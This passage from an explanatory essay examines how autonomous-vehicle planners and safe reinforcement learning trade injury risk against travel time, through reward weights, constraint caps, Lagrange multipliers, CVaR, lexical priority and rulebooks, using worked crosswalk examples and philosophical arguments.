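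Designers have a practical excuse for setting low crash penalties, since a program that loses many points for its early crashes may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, but the designer must still specify that value.

Tuning by trial and error has continued. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) describes weights set by "preliminary empirical tuning", with priority given to avoiding collisions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for reaching the destination, minus 10 for hitting another vehicle and minus 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores zero, and we ignore the smaller rewards for speed and progress, a trip that ends either at the destination, with probability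 p, or in hitting a pedestrian breaks even when 25p = 15(1 − p), so p is 37.5%. On these points alone, setting out with a 62.5% chance of hitting a pedestrian would be as good as staying parked. The points may not be the system's whole objective, because safe reinforcement learning often adds separate limits on risk, and working out the system's price of risk would mean checking those limits too.

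Even a carefully chosen weight may not match the price of risk implied by the car's behavior. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that varying the weights in its planner's reward barely changed performance on a driving benchmark, whereas removing whole terms made it noticeably worse. The crosswalk example shows one way a change in weight can have no effect, since every λ between 1,111 and 11,111 leads to the same speed of 20 km/h. A team therefore has to calculate the price from what the car does as well as read it from the program.

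### Numbers that do not look like prices

Some numbers that affect the price of risk look like technical details, such as how far ahead the system plans. The Munich planner minimises a total cost for risk, comfort and mobility over the next two seconds. Harm 2.1 seconds ahead has no weight until a later plan covers it. Geisslinger chose two seconds because longer plans took more computing time without a significant improvement, while a one-second plan was too short to assess the risk of overtaking.

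Those reasons are sensible, but the choice can still be dangerous at high speed. A car at 100 km/h covers 56 metres in two seconds. Even if it starts braking immediately, at the 6.5 metres per second squared assumed earlier, it needs 59 metres to stop. A stationary obstacle could therefore enter the plan too late for the car to stop before reaching it.

Some planners also give later harm less weight. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, multiply the risk at each future moment by a discount that the user can design. A discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second would leave harm two seconds away with 82% of its weight, while a factor of 0.9 would leave it with 12%. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) applies a factor of 0.99 to the points for good driving but scores a collision −5 whenever it happens within a 3.2-second stretch. Leaving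 the drivable area by more than half a metre also scores −5, so running onto a grass verge can receive the same score as killing a pedestrian.

The Munich planner has a separate cost for the worst harm that could happen, however unlikely, which is the harm H, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised to a power. Geisslinger set this exponent empirically, to bring the cost into a similar range to the other costs. If H is 0.5, an exponent of 1 gives a cost of 0.5, while an exponent of 5 gives about 0.03, one-sixteenth as much. In their 2022 simulations, Geisslinger and colleagues gave equal weight to each of the ethical principles the planner uses to distribute risk among road users. Equal weights don't ensure that the principles have equal influence, because the exponent also determines the size of one of the terms.

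The planner also scores the risk to each road user by the riskiest moment on the path. Passing close to a cyclist for two seconds therefore gets the same risk score as passing equally close for a tenth of a second. Geisslinger acknowledges that this is an approximation.

Proxy measures add unintended trade-offs. In at least 13 of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, the objective rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also penalizes a car for moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

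Other teams have the program infer its reward from recordings of human drivers or from people's choices between pairs of trips. If the reward is a neural network, the price of risk is spread across its parameters, so engineers can't look it up. Knox and colleagues see no way to verify a learned reward without already knowing the right objective. But their comparison with a parked car also works on learned rewards, so a team can at least catch gross errors.

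### Goods that may have no common measure

Some philosophers doubt that there is a right price. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose a team can't say whether 20 or 30 km/h is better at the crosswalk. If the two were exactly equal, saving one more hour per million passes at 30 km/h would make 30 km/h the better option. The team would probably still be undecided, which suggests that the options were never equal. Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argued that people properly value different goods in different ways, which a single scale misrepresents.

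Ruth Chang, another philosopher, calls such options "on a par", meaning that people can compare them, but none is better and they are not equally good. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang proposes that a machine facing such a choice should halt and wait for a human. A car approaching the van at 30 km/h can't do that, so the human would have to decide during the car's design. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats such decisions as political because the people affected have different interests and unequal power.

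*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes a similar objection from Isaiah Berlin and concludes that, if he is right, no consistent utility function can completely represent human values. Engineers often respond by keeping the whole Pareto frontier and leaving its options unranked. The paper replies that such methods "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". That is true at the crosswalk, where the car still has to drive at one of the four speeds.

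So even if lives and hours have no common measure, choosing 20 km/h sets the rate of exchange between 1,111 and 11,111 hours per injury, whatever the designers believe about value. Raz and Chang could accept this arithmetic and still deny that the designers judged 20 km/h the best speed, since people can pick between options without ranking them.

The arithmetic also doesn't establish that the rate is a good one. The states that raised their speed limits accepted a death for every 125,000 hours saved, but that doesn't mean they were right to. Anderson made a related objection to prices derived from wages for dangerous jobs. Someone may accept extra pay for dangerous work to support a family, without agreeing that the money is worth the risk. This objection matters here because the value of a statistical life is based partly on such wages.

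A team that can't agree on a price may still agree on a range. If everyone accepts that avoiding a serious injury is worth between 500 and 20,000 hours of delay, the team can rule out 40 km/h, which is the best speed only at prices below 278 hours. The team would need some other reason to choose among the remaining speeds of 30, 20 and 10 km/h.

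## Choosing between a price and a cap

A team that can't agree on how many hours of delay an injury is worth may still agree on how many injuries are too many. It can then give the optimiser that number as a cap and leave the price of risk unstated. With D, H and λ standing for delay, injuries and the price of risk as before, the two forms are:

Price: minimise D(v) + λH(v)

Cap: minimise D(v) subject to H(v) ≤ c

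Here v is the car's speed and c is the cap. The team can either set the price λ and then find out how many injuries result, or cap the number of injuries and then find out how much delay the cap causes.

### The shadow price of a cap

The delays in the crosswalk table follow the formula D(v) = 40,000/v − 1,000, with v in km/h. The invented injury figures lie close to the curve H(v) = 2(v/40)³, which gives 0.84 at 30 km/h, 0.25 at 20 and 0.03 at 10. With these formulas, the car can choose any speed. Under a cap of 0.5 injuries, it may go at most about 25.2 km/h, which causes 587 hours of delay.

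To find the price that this cap implies, mathematicians combine the objective and the cap in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(v, λ) = D(v) + λ(H(v) − c)

The weight λ is now a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λc is the same at every speed, so whichever speed minimises L also minimises D + λH. What remains is to find the λ at which that speed exactly meets the cap. At the minimum, a tiny change in speed leaves L unchanged, so D′(v) + λH′(v) = 0, where the dashes mark rates of change. Therefore:

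λ = −D′(v)/H′(v)

At 25.2 km/h this comes to about 1,058 hours per injury, which is the cap's shadow price. Loosening the cap slightly, to 0.51, would let the car drive at 25.4 km/h and save 10.4 hours, which is nearly the same rate, at about 1,040 hours per additional injury.

The multiplier also shows how tight a cap is. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of motion planning for cars, a multiplier of zero indicates that the car is safely inside the cap, a finite nonzero multiplier indicates that it is at the limit, and an infinite one indicates that it can't meet the cap.

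If the car has only the four speeds in the table, it drives at 20 km/h under a cap of 0.5 injuries and causes 0.2. Loosening the cap to 0.6 changes nothing, so the cap's shadow price is zero. Once the cap reaches 0.8, the car speeds up to 30 km/h and the delay drops from 1,000 hours to 333.

The car could use up the slack by choosing between 20 and 30 km/h at random, with equal odds. It would then cause exactly 0.5 injuries and 667 hours of delay per million passes, and the shadow price would be 1,111 hours per injury. At that price, 20 km/h, 30 km/h and every mix of them get the same score, so the price can't select the even mix.

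### A speed that no price selects

A cap can always reproduce a choice made with a price. Suppose the best speed at some price causes h injuries. No other speed with h or fewer injuries can have less delay, because that speed would have scored better at the same price. A cap of h therefore leads to the same speed, or to one exactly as good.

The reverse does not always hold, because a cap can select a speed that no price would. Suppose 30 km/h caused 1.5 injuries per million passes instead of 0.8. It would beat 40 km/h only at prices above 667 hours per injury, and it would beat 20 km/h only at prices below 513. No price satisfies both conditions, although 30 km/h is still on the Pareto frontier. A cap of 1.6 injuries per million passes would select 30 km/h because, of the four speeds, it is the fastest that meets the cap.

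Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state in *Position* that a price and a cap agree if the objective and the capped quantity are both convex and some technical conditions hold. A curve is convex if a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. The smooth formulas for D and H are convex. With 1.5 injuries at 30 km/h, the frontier has a dent, and no weighted sum can reach the points in it. Real roads may well produce such dents, since injuries can fall sharply once a car is slow enough to stop within the distance it can see. Ramirez and colleagues note that convexity is rare in neural network training.

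Choosing speeds at random would fill the dent in the trade-off curve. A car that drove at 40 km/h on 72% of passes and at 20 km/h on the rest would cause about 1.5 injuries, the same as at a steady 30 km/h, with 280 hours of delay instead of 333. But pedestrians would find it harder to predict the speed of the next car. A city could reasonably prefer a steady 30 km/h and accept the extra delay.

### What to cap

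The crosswalk cap limits expected harm, but a team can cap other measures of risk. For example, design A might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring one person, while design B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring 100 people, perhaps because a fault would affect many cars at once.

| Measure of risk | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability of any injury | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
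| 99.99% quantile | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR over the worst 1 in 10,000 cases | 1 | 10 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |

A cap on expected injuries would accept both designs or reject both. A chance constraint, which caps the probability that something goes wrong, would reject only design A if the limit on the probability of any injury were 1 in 10,000. The constraint doesn't depend on how many people are hurt, so design B would pass even if its fault injured 10,000 people.

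Dixit's thesis on robot navigation, *Risk-Aware Planning and Control in Extreme Environments* (2023), shows that a chance constraint caps a quantile and so does not account for how bad the cases beyond it are. For injuries, the 99.99% quantile is the smallest number n for which the probability of n or fewer injuries is at least 99.99%.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm in those worst cases. For design A, each of the worst 1 in 10,000 cases involves one injury, so the average is 1. For design B, the worst ten cases in 100,000 consist of one with 100 injuries and nine with none, so the average is 10. The general formula, which Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, also uses, is:

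CVaR = the minimum over β of β + E[max(X − β, 0)]/(1 − α)

Here X is the harm, E is the average over all cases, and α is 0.9999. The minimum is 1 for design A, at β = 1, and 10 for design B, at β = 0, the same values as before.

A cap on CVaR also caps the corresponding quantile, because the average of the worst cases can't be lower than the mildest of them. CVaR is also useful when a system faces several hazards, because the CVaR of the total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. The quantile of the total, however, can be more than the sum of the separate quantiles. Suppose two independent hazards each have a 0.6 in 10,000 chance of causing one injury. The 99.99% quantile for each is zero injuries, but the chance of at least one injury is about 1.2 in 10,000, so the 99.99% quantile of the total is one injury.

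The share of cases that CVaR averages over sets how cautious the system is. In Dixit's simulations of a robot crossing rough ground, the robot typically took shorter paths when the average covered nearly all cases, and safer paths when it covered only the worst few per cent. But the worst cases are rare, so engineers have little data on them. Planners usually estimate CVaR from many random samples, which can take too long for a moving car.

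A cap on the worst case doesn't require probabilities, but somebody still has to decide which cases are possible. Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023), in *RADIUS*, ran 10,000 simulated trips on a busy highway. One planner, REFINE, avoided everywhere another vehicle could plausibly be, defined as anywhere within five standard deviations of its predicted position. It never crashed, but it stopped before the end of the route in 39% of runs. Their own planner, RADIUS, accepted plans with a collision probability of up to 5%. It stopped early in 18.9% of runs and crashed in 0.8%.

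Liu and colleagues also varied the cap for left turns across oncoming traffic, with 1,000 simulated turns at each level.

| Cap on collision probability | Turns ending in a crash | Average time of successful turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 8.9 s |
| 5% | 0.1% | 8.8 s |
| 10% | 0.5% | 8.2 s |
| 20% | 1.3% | 6.1 s |
| 50% | 4.4% | 5.9 s |

The crash rates are well below the caps because RADIUS deliberately overestimates the risk. A cap on a planner's estimate is therefore different from a cap on real crashes, and a planner that underestimated the risk could crash more often than the cap allows.

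The table also gives a rough price of risk. Raising the cap from 10% to 20% saved about 2.1 seconds per turn and caused eight more crashes per 1,000 turns, which is a little over four minutes of travel time saved per additional crash. Going from 20% to 50% saved about six seconds per additional crash. Nobody would accept either rate on a real road. A team that looked only at the caps might not notice how little time each additional crash saved.

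### Caps in trained systems

A planner can check a cap each time it plans. A system that learns by trial and error needs the cap during training, and researchers usually describe this task as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which brings it a reward and a cost and leads, with certain probabilities, to a next state. Training looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that solves this problem:

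maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the cap. Both totals usually weight later steps slightly less.

The usual method turns the cap into a price and keeps adjusting the price. The system trains for a while on reward minus λ times cost, and then the program updates λ. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on training several agents together, gives the standard rule:

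new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. With a cap of 25, a measured cost of 35 and η at 0.01, λ goes up by 0.1, and the next round of training penalises cost more heavily. If the cost then drops to 20, λ comes down by 0.05. Because the policy takes time to respond, cost can swing above and below the cap, much as room temperature swings around a thermostat's setting.

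In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested this approach on simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes without touching hazards. Robots trained without a cap collected high rewards by behaving dangerously. Those trained with an adjustable multiplier collected less reward but kept their safety violations close to the limit, more reliably than robots trained with a more elaborate method designed for such caps.

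Ramirez and colleagues compared adjustable multipliers with fixed weights on a small classification task in 2025. The program had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. An adjustable multiplier came that close at 15 of 20 settings of η. It reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires another full training run.

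*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for simulated robots. The next table is for Ant, a four-legged robot that earns reward for moving and incurs cost for going too fast. Its cost is capped at 25, and the last column gives the share of training updates at which the cost was over the cap.

| Training method | Reward | Cost | Updates over the cap |
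|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5,978 | 958 | not reported |
| Standard adjustable multiplier | 3,206 | 22.5 | 38.7% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 3,200 | 19.7 | 6.7% |

The robot lost nearly half its reward by meeting the cap. Yu and colleagues' method reduced the violations with almost no further loss of reward by raising the multiplier early. It adds two averages of cost over recent runs, one plain and one that gives more weight to the runs with the best scores, and starts penalising cost when the sum exceeds the cap. If every run had the same cost, the penalty would start once that cost exceeded half the cap.

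To check whether the improvement came only from having a stricter cap, Yu and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed early start. That version exceeded the cap at 24.8% of updates, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the continual adjustment.

Training with a cap still doesn't guarantee that a system will stay under it. On another simulated robot, Swimmer, the standard multiplier method finished with an average cost of 28.0, above the cap of 25. The newer method finished at 20.4, but it exceeded the cap at 27.1% of updates during training. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but would matter for a robot that learned among people.

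A single cap also pools the risk from every situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a cap can't guarantee safety in any particular state. A car could meet a city-wide cap on injuries by driving very carefully on most streets and recklessly past one school. Some newer methods therefore learn a separate multiplier for each state, although the paper warns that this can make the swings in training worse.

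### Rules and consequences

Gerdes and Thornton connect prices and caps with two traditions in ethics. They see a weighted sum of costs as a direct counterpart of consequentialism, which judges an action by its results. They compare mathematical constraints to the rules of deontology, which holds that some actions are wrong even when they would bring about a better result. They would rather forbid a car to hit a pedestrian than weight a collision a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, partly because an optimiser may produce extreme or rapidly changing commands when one weight is vastly larger than the others.

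They would treat traffic laws as costs, because human drivers weigh them against other aims. In cities, for example, drivers cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked vehicle.

The comparison works well for a rule such as "do not hit pedestrians", but less well for a cap on risk. A cap of 0.5 injuries per million passes allows one injury every two million passes, and a consequentialist could accept it because it limits a result. At the crosswalk, a cap of 0.5 and a price of 1,058 hours per injury also lead to the same speed, so nobody could tell from the car's behaviour which ethical view its designers held.

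A price and a cap can lead to different choices when circumstances change. At a price of 1,500 hours per injury, the best speed in the original table is 20 km/h. If every car carried two passengers instead of one, each delay would waste twice as many passenger-hours, and the best speed at the same price would be 30 km/h. Expected injuries would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 because delays would affect more people. A cap of 0.5 expected injuries would keep the speed at 20 km/h. Anyone who thinks that a pedestrian's protection shouldn't depend on the number of passengers has a reason to prefer the cap.

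But a cap doesn't reward the optimiser for reducing harm below the limit. With the improved corner sensor described earlier, the car would stay under a cap of 0.5 even at 40 km/h, so the optimiser would raise its speed from 20 to 40 km/h, and pedestrian injuries would double from 0.2 to 0.4 per million passes. The passengers would get all the benefit of the sensor. At a price of 5,000 hours per injury, the car would instead go from 20 to 30 km/h, and injuries would fall from 0.2 to 0.16.

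A team can combine the two forms:

minimise D(v) + λH(v) subject to H(v) ≤ c

With the new sensor, and with both a price of 5,000 and a cap of 0.5, the car drives at 30 km/h. The cap limits harm however many passengers there are, and the price makes the optimiser reduce harm further whenever doing so gives up little utility.

Caps also make it easier to hold a team accountable. Ramirez and colleagues argue that others can check a stated limit, and that anyone who raises it visibly weakens the requirement. Lowering a weight weakens the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. They still recommend weights for preferences that have no natural threshold, such as passenger comfort, where a cap would draw a sharp line between nearly identical rides.

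### When information seems to hurt

The main objection to chance constraints is that they can make free information look harmful. Suppose a car saves 10 seconds each time it overtakes a slow vehicle. In 4 of every 100 gaps in the traffic, a motorcycle that the car can't see is approaching, and overtaking would cause a crash. (These odds are far too high for a real road but keep the arithmetic simple.) Under a 5% cap on the probability of a crash, the car may overtake in every gap and saves 1,000 seconds per 100 gaps.

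Now the car gets a free sensor that detects every motorcycle. In 96 gaps the probability of a crash is zero, and the car overtakes. In the other four it is 100%, so the cap forbids overtaking. The car saves only 960 seconds, so the sensor has made it worse off by its own objective. A poorer sensor that detected half the motorcycles would reduce the saving by less. The cap would forbid overtaking in two gaps, and the risk in the rest would be about 2%, so the car would save 980 seconds.

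*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which partial and perfect information both had negative value, and perfect information was the worse of the two. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (Hogan, Morris and Thompson, 1981) adds other criticisms of chance-constrained programming and calls it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

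Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints in the 1950s, defended them. They answered Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), and in their 1983 response they said that their critics' example contained an error. Hogan, Morris and Thompson argued in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that the point was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

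One reply to the objection is that the cap should apply to the whole policy in advance, not to each situation as it arises. The policy "overtake in every gap" causes crashes 4% of the time, so it meets a 5% cap with or without the sensor. The car can always ignore the sensor, so having the sensor can't reduce the time saved. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that are unsure of the probabilities themselves. Free information can hurt an agent only if the agent has to act on it.

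This reply removes the paradox but leaves a worse problem, because the advance cap allows a policy that nobody would defend. If the objective counts only time, the best policy that meets the cap is to overtake in all 100 gaps, including the four in which the car can detect the motorcycle coming.

Both results occur because crashes appear in the cap but not in the objective. The sensor adds 40 seconds and prevents four crashes, so it is worth using if the price per crash is above 10 seconds. If the objective includes such a price and the cap applies to the whole policy, the car overtakes in the 96 clear gaps and waits in the other four.

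Adding a price changes the problem, as Irving LaValle (1987) pointed out, but a designer is free to change it, and the motorcycle example is a good reason to do so. LaValle was replying to a 1985 paper by R. Jagannathan that restated chance-constrained problems in terms of utility, so that information behaved normally. He argued that the restated problem was not equivalent to the original and so did not refute Blau. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, again found it difficult to explain the value of information using chance constraints alone.

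A constrained Markov decision process caps risk over a whole policy, so it can tolerate high risk in a particular place. RADIUS instead applies its cap to each plan, using the latest sensor readings, so a better sensor could make it stop more often. Those extra stops are desirable when the car has just detected a motorcycle.

### When no option meets the cap

Sometimes every available option exceeds the cap. If a child steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 km/h, the car needs about 7.9 metres to stop and may have no room to swerve. An optimiser that only discards options over the cap would have nothing left to choose from, even though the car still has to act.

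Gerdes and Thornton suggest replacing the cap with a very high penalty for exceeding it, so that the car breaks the limit by as little as possible. Higher penalties can protect the more important limits, such as those on hitting pedestrians. However, a penalty that is too low will not keep the car within the cap. Suppose a team replaces the crosswalk cap of 0.5 injuries per million passes with a penalty on each injury above that rate. The penalty must exceed about 2,200 hours per excess injury, or the optimiser will select 30 km/h even though 20 km/h meets the cap.

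Wongpiromsarn's method also counts only the risk above the cap. If the cap on collision probability is 5% and the available plans carry risks of 8% and 12%, their excesses are 3 and 7 percentage points, so the method selects the 8% plan. Plans at 2% and 4% both have an excess of zero, so the choice between them depends on other rules, such as those on comfort or travel time.

Each RADIUS plan ends with a braking manoeuvre that stops the car, and the planner checks the risk of that manoeuvre before the plan begins. If it can't find an acceptable new plan in time, the car carries out the braking it has already checked. In the highway simulations, a rival planner without such a fallback kept its speed while it searched for a new plan, and it crashed in 74.4% of runs. Some of those crashes happened because the rival checked for collisions only at separate moments and could miss those in between.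 Liu and colleagues also count stopping as safe, although a stationary car on a real highway is a hazard.

A team may also find during design that it can't meet its cap. At the crosswalk, a cap of 0.01 injuries per million passes would rule out even 10 km/h, which causes 0.02. The multiplier would then keep rising without end in training, which Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating as a warning that the system may be unable to meet the cap. The team could fit the corner sensor, which would bring injuries at 10 km/h down to 0.004, or send its cars along another street. If neither is practical, it should openly ask whoever set the cap to reconsider it, instead of lowering the penalty until the cars move again.

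## Giving safety strict priority

Trading injuries against saved time at a fixed rate implies that enough small time savings can justify an injury, which many people reject. At 5,000 hours per serious injury, saving 3.6 seconds for each of 5 million passengers is worth one seriously injured pedestrian. People who find this wrong may want a stricter rule, under which no amount of saved time could outweigh an injury. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

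The idea has a lot of intuitive support. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) reports that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it "obviously true" that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a life. But Smith adds that many of us would happily drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, even though the drive might kill someone.

Under strict priority, the car at the crosswalk would compare speeds by expected injuries and use delay only to break a tie. No two speeds in the table tie, so the delay figures don't affect the choice, and the car drives at 10 km/h, the slowest speed listed. If it could choose any speed, a slower one would always be better, and it would never set off.

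### Three ways to treat a risk

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that anyone who gives strict priority to avoiding some harm has three ways to treat an action that only might cause it.

Zero tolerance forbids any action with a nonzero probability of harm. But almost every action has some chance of causing almost any harm. Huemer's example is a person who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong. Anything this person does might break a promise they have forgotten making, so zero tolerance would forbid them from doing anything. Staying still also carries risk, since a parked car could force a cyclist out into traffic.

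Tolerance up to certainty forbids an action only if the harm is certain, which it almost never is. A car that estimated a 99.9% chance of hitting someone could drive on if the benefit to its passengers were large enough.

A threshold forbids an action if its probability of harm exceeds some level, whatever the benefit, and allows trade-offs below that level. This is closer to how people behave, but somebody has to choose the level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions the worry that nobody can give a principled reason for choosing 0.1% over 0.2%. Huemer's main objection is that any threshold gives inconsistent answers about combinations of actions.

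Some philosophers would narrow the rule to intended harm and treat foreseen side effects separately. Huemer replies that people would still have to decide how sure they must be that their target is not innocent. The narrower rule also would not help a car designer, because injuries at a crosswalk are side effects of getting passengers to their destinations, so the rule would permit any speed.

### The two skiers

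The best-known example of the inconsistency comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save the ten people below each skier only by shooting that skier. Under your moral theory, you should shoot a skier who is doing this deliberately, but you must never kill one who doesn't know about the danger. You can't be sure which kind either skier is.

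Suppose the threshold is 1%, and each skier independently has a 0.9% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is:

1 − (1 − 0.009)² ≈ 1.79%

Shooting both therefore exceeds the threshold, although each shot on its own is below it. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

It conflicts with a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude actions that interfere with each other, as when cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off. The principle still applies to the skiers, because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

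You might reply that the threshold should apply to each shot separately, so that you may shoot both skiers. Jackson and Smith imagine that you have only one bullet but can hit both skiers with it. That shot carries a 1.79% risk, so the threshold forbids it. It is hard to believe that killing both skiers is permissible with two bullets but forbidden with one.

Applying the threshold to the total risk doesn't work well either. Huemer considers a court that convicts people only when their chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold. If the threshold were 1% and each convicted person had about a 0.001% chance of being innocent, the total risk would reach the threshold after about 1,000 convictions, and the court would have to stop convicting people.

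A car company also has to choose whether its threshold covers a pass, a car or a fleet, because strict priority doesn't determine this. At 20 km/h, the car in the crosswalk table seriously injures someone about once in 5 million passes, which is far below a 1% threshold for each pass. Over a million passes, the chance of at least one serious injury is about 18%, which is well above 1%.

### Replies to the problem

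One reply is that risks to different people should not be added together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), who apply the threshold to each person separately. On this view, you may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 0.9% risk of being wrongly killed. The problem returns if two actions endanger the same person.

Huemer also shows that a limit on the risk to each person can favour spreading harm around. Suppose the threshold is 10% and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The threshold forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10%.

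*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) rejects a different premise, that every risk above zero has to count. As Martin Smith describes it, the paper's theory has two parts. The first gives each outcome separate scores for the higher and lower values, instead of treating a death as infinitely bad. Suppose a doctor must choose among three drugs that could kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs come out equally bad, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. With separate scores, the doctor can choose the drug least likely to kill.

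The second part ignores risks that are small enough. This lets people drive to the pharmacy, but someone has to set the threshold. The result also depends on how they divide up the risks. A 2% chance of injuring someone might consist of a 0.1% chance for each of 20 pedestrians, and a rule that ignored each 0.1% would ignore the whole 2%.

Smith accepts both parts but judges whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not how probable it is. If an outcome is only as abnormal as the most normal way it could happen, many remote risks don't add up to a serious one. Smith presents this as a way to extend decision theory and does not argue that anything deserves strict priority. The measure would work badly for a fleet of cars, because a brake failure is abnormal however many cars are on the road, but a large enough fleet will have brake failures regularly and its operator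 ought to plan for them.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) instead deny that lesser goods add up without limit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, saving lives is worth at most 100 points, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. But a 9% risk of killing one subtracts only 90 points, so saving enough people can justify it. The limit on justifiable risk is 10%, the ratio of 100 to 1,000.

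The drawback of this reply is that each additional person helped counts for less than the one before. Smith objects that this places different values on different people's wellbeing. One passenger's ten-minute delay, for example, would matter less because many others had already been delayed.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance, without averaging over outcomes. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Each has a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2.

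Tarsney then imagines that he has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than either, and breaking one is worse. If the chance that he promised is 50%, painting is certain to be worth at least 5 and has a 50% chance of being worth more than 20. Going to the game has a 50% chance of being worth 20 and a 50% chance of breaking a promise, so painting dominates it. At 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, compared with 49% for painting, and neither option dominates.

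This gives a threshold of 50%, which isn't arbitrary because it follows from the argument. Tarsney acknowledges that it is far too lenient for serious harms, since a judge shouldn't punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats it as a minimum standard that other principles might tighten.

Tarsney deals with the skiers by denying that a combination of choices has its own risk to compare with the threshold. Someone who could shoot either skier alone makes two choices, even when carrying out both with one bullet. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is one choice, and its risk is 1.79%. So you may shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

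A car company could exploit this. Engineers who set one speed for a thousand crosswalks make a single choice with an 18% chance of an injury per million passes. Software that lets them set the speed at each crosswalk separately turns this into a thousand choices, each with a risk of about 0.02%, even if they enter 20 km/h every time.

Huemer's own solution is to give up strict priority. If a harm that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight W, then a probability p of that harm has a weight of p × W, which can be compared with the benefits. W can be large enough that only extreme benefits would justify a likely death. This avoids the inconsistency, but saving 3.6 seconds for each of enough passengers would again outweigh an injury.

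### Rulebooks

In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks, an engineering version of strict priority that ranks the rules a self-driving car should follow. As Wongpiromsarn explains, each rule has a violation score for the car's behaviour, which is zero if the car fully complies. A rule can cover safety, traffic law or passenger comfort.

Avoiding collisions has priority over using turn signals correctly, while staying on the drivable surface and respecting the direction of the lane might have equal rank. The ranking can also be partial, so some rules, such as protecting property and protecting animals, may not be ranked against each other. One way of driving is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-priority rule.

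The original rulebooks score a drive after it has happened, when the pedestrians' movements are known. Wongpiromsarn's 2026 version scores plans in advance. Each rule has its own risk measure and threshold, and only risk above the threshold counts, so all plans at or below it tie on that rule.

Without the threshold, lower-priority rules would matter only in the rare case that two plans had exactly the same collision risk. If one plan had a risk of 2.0001% and another 2.0002%, the car would have to take the first, even if that meant stopping in traffic for a minute.

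### A car approaching pedestrians

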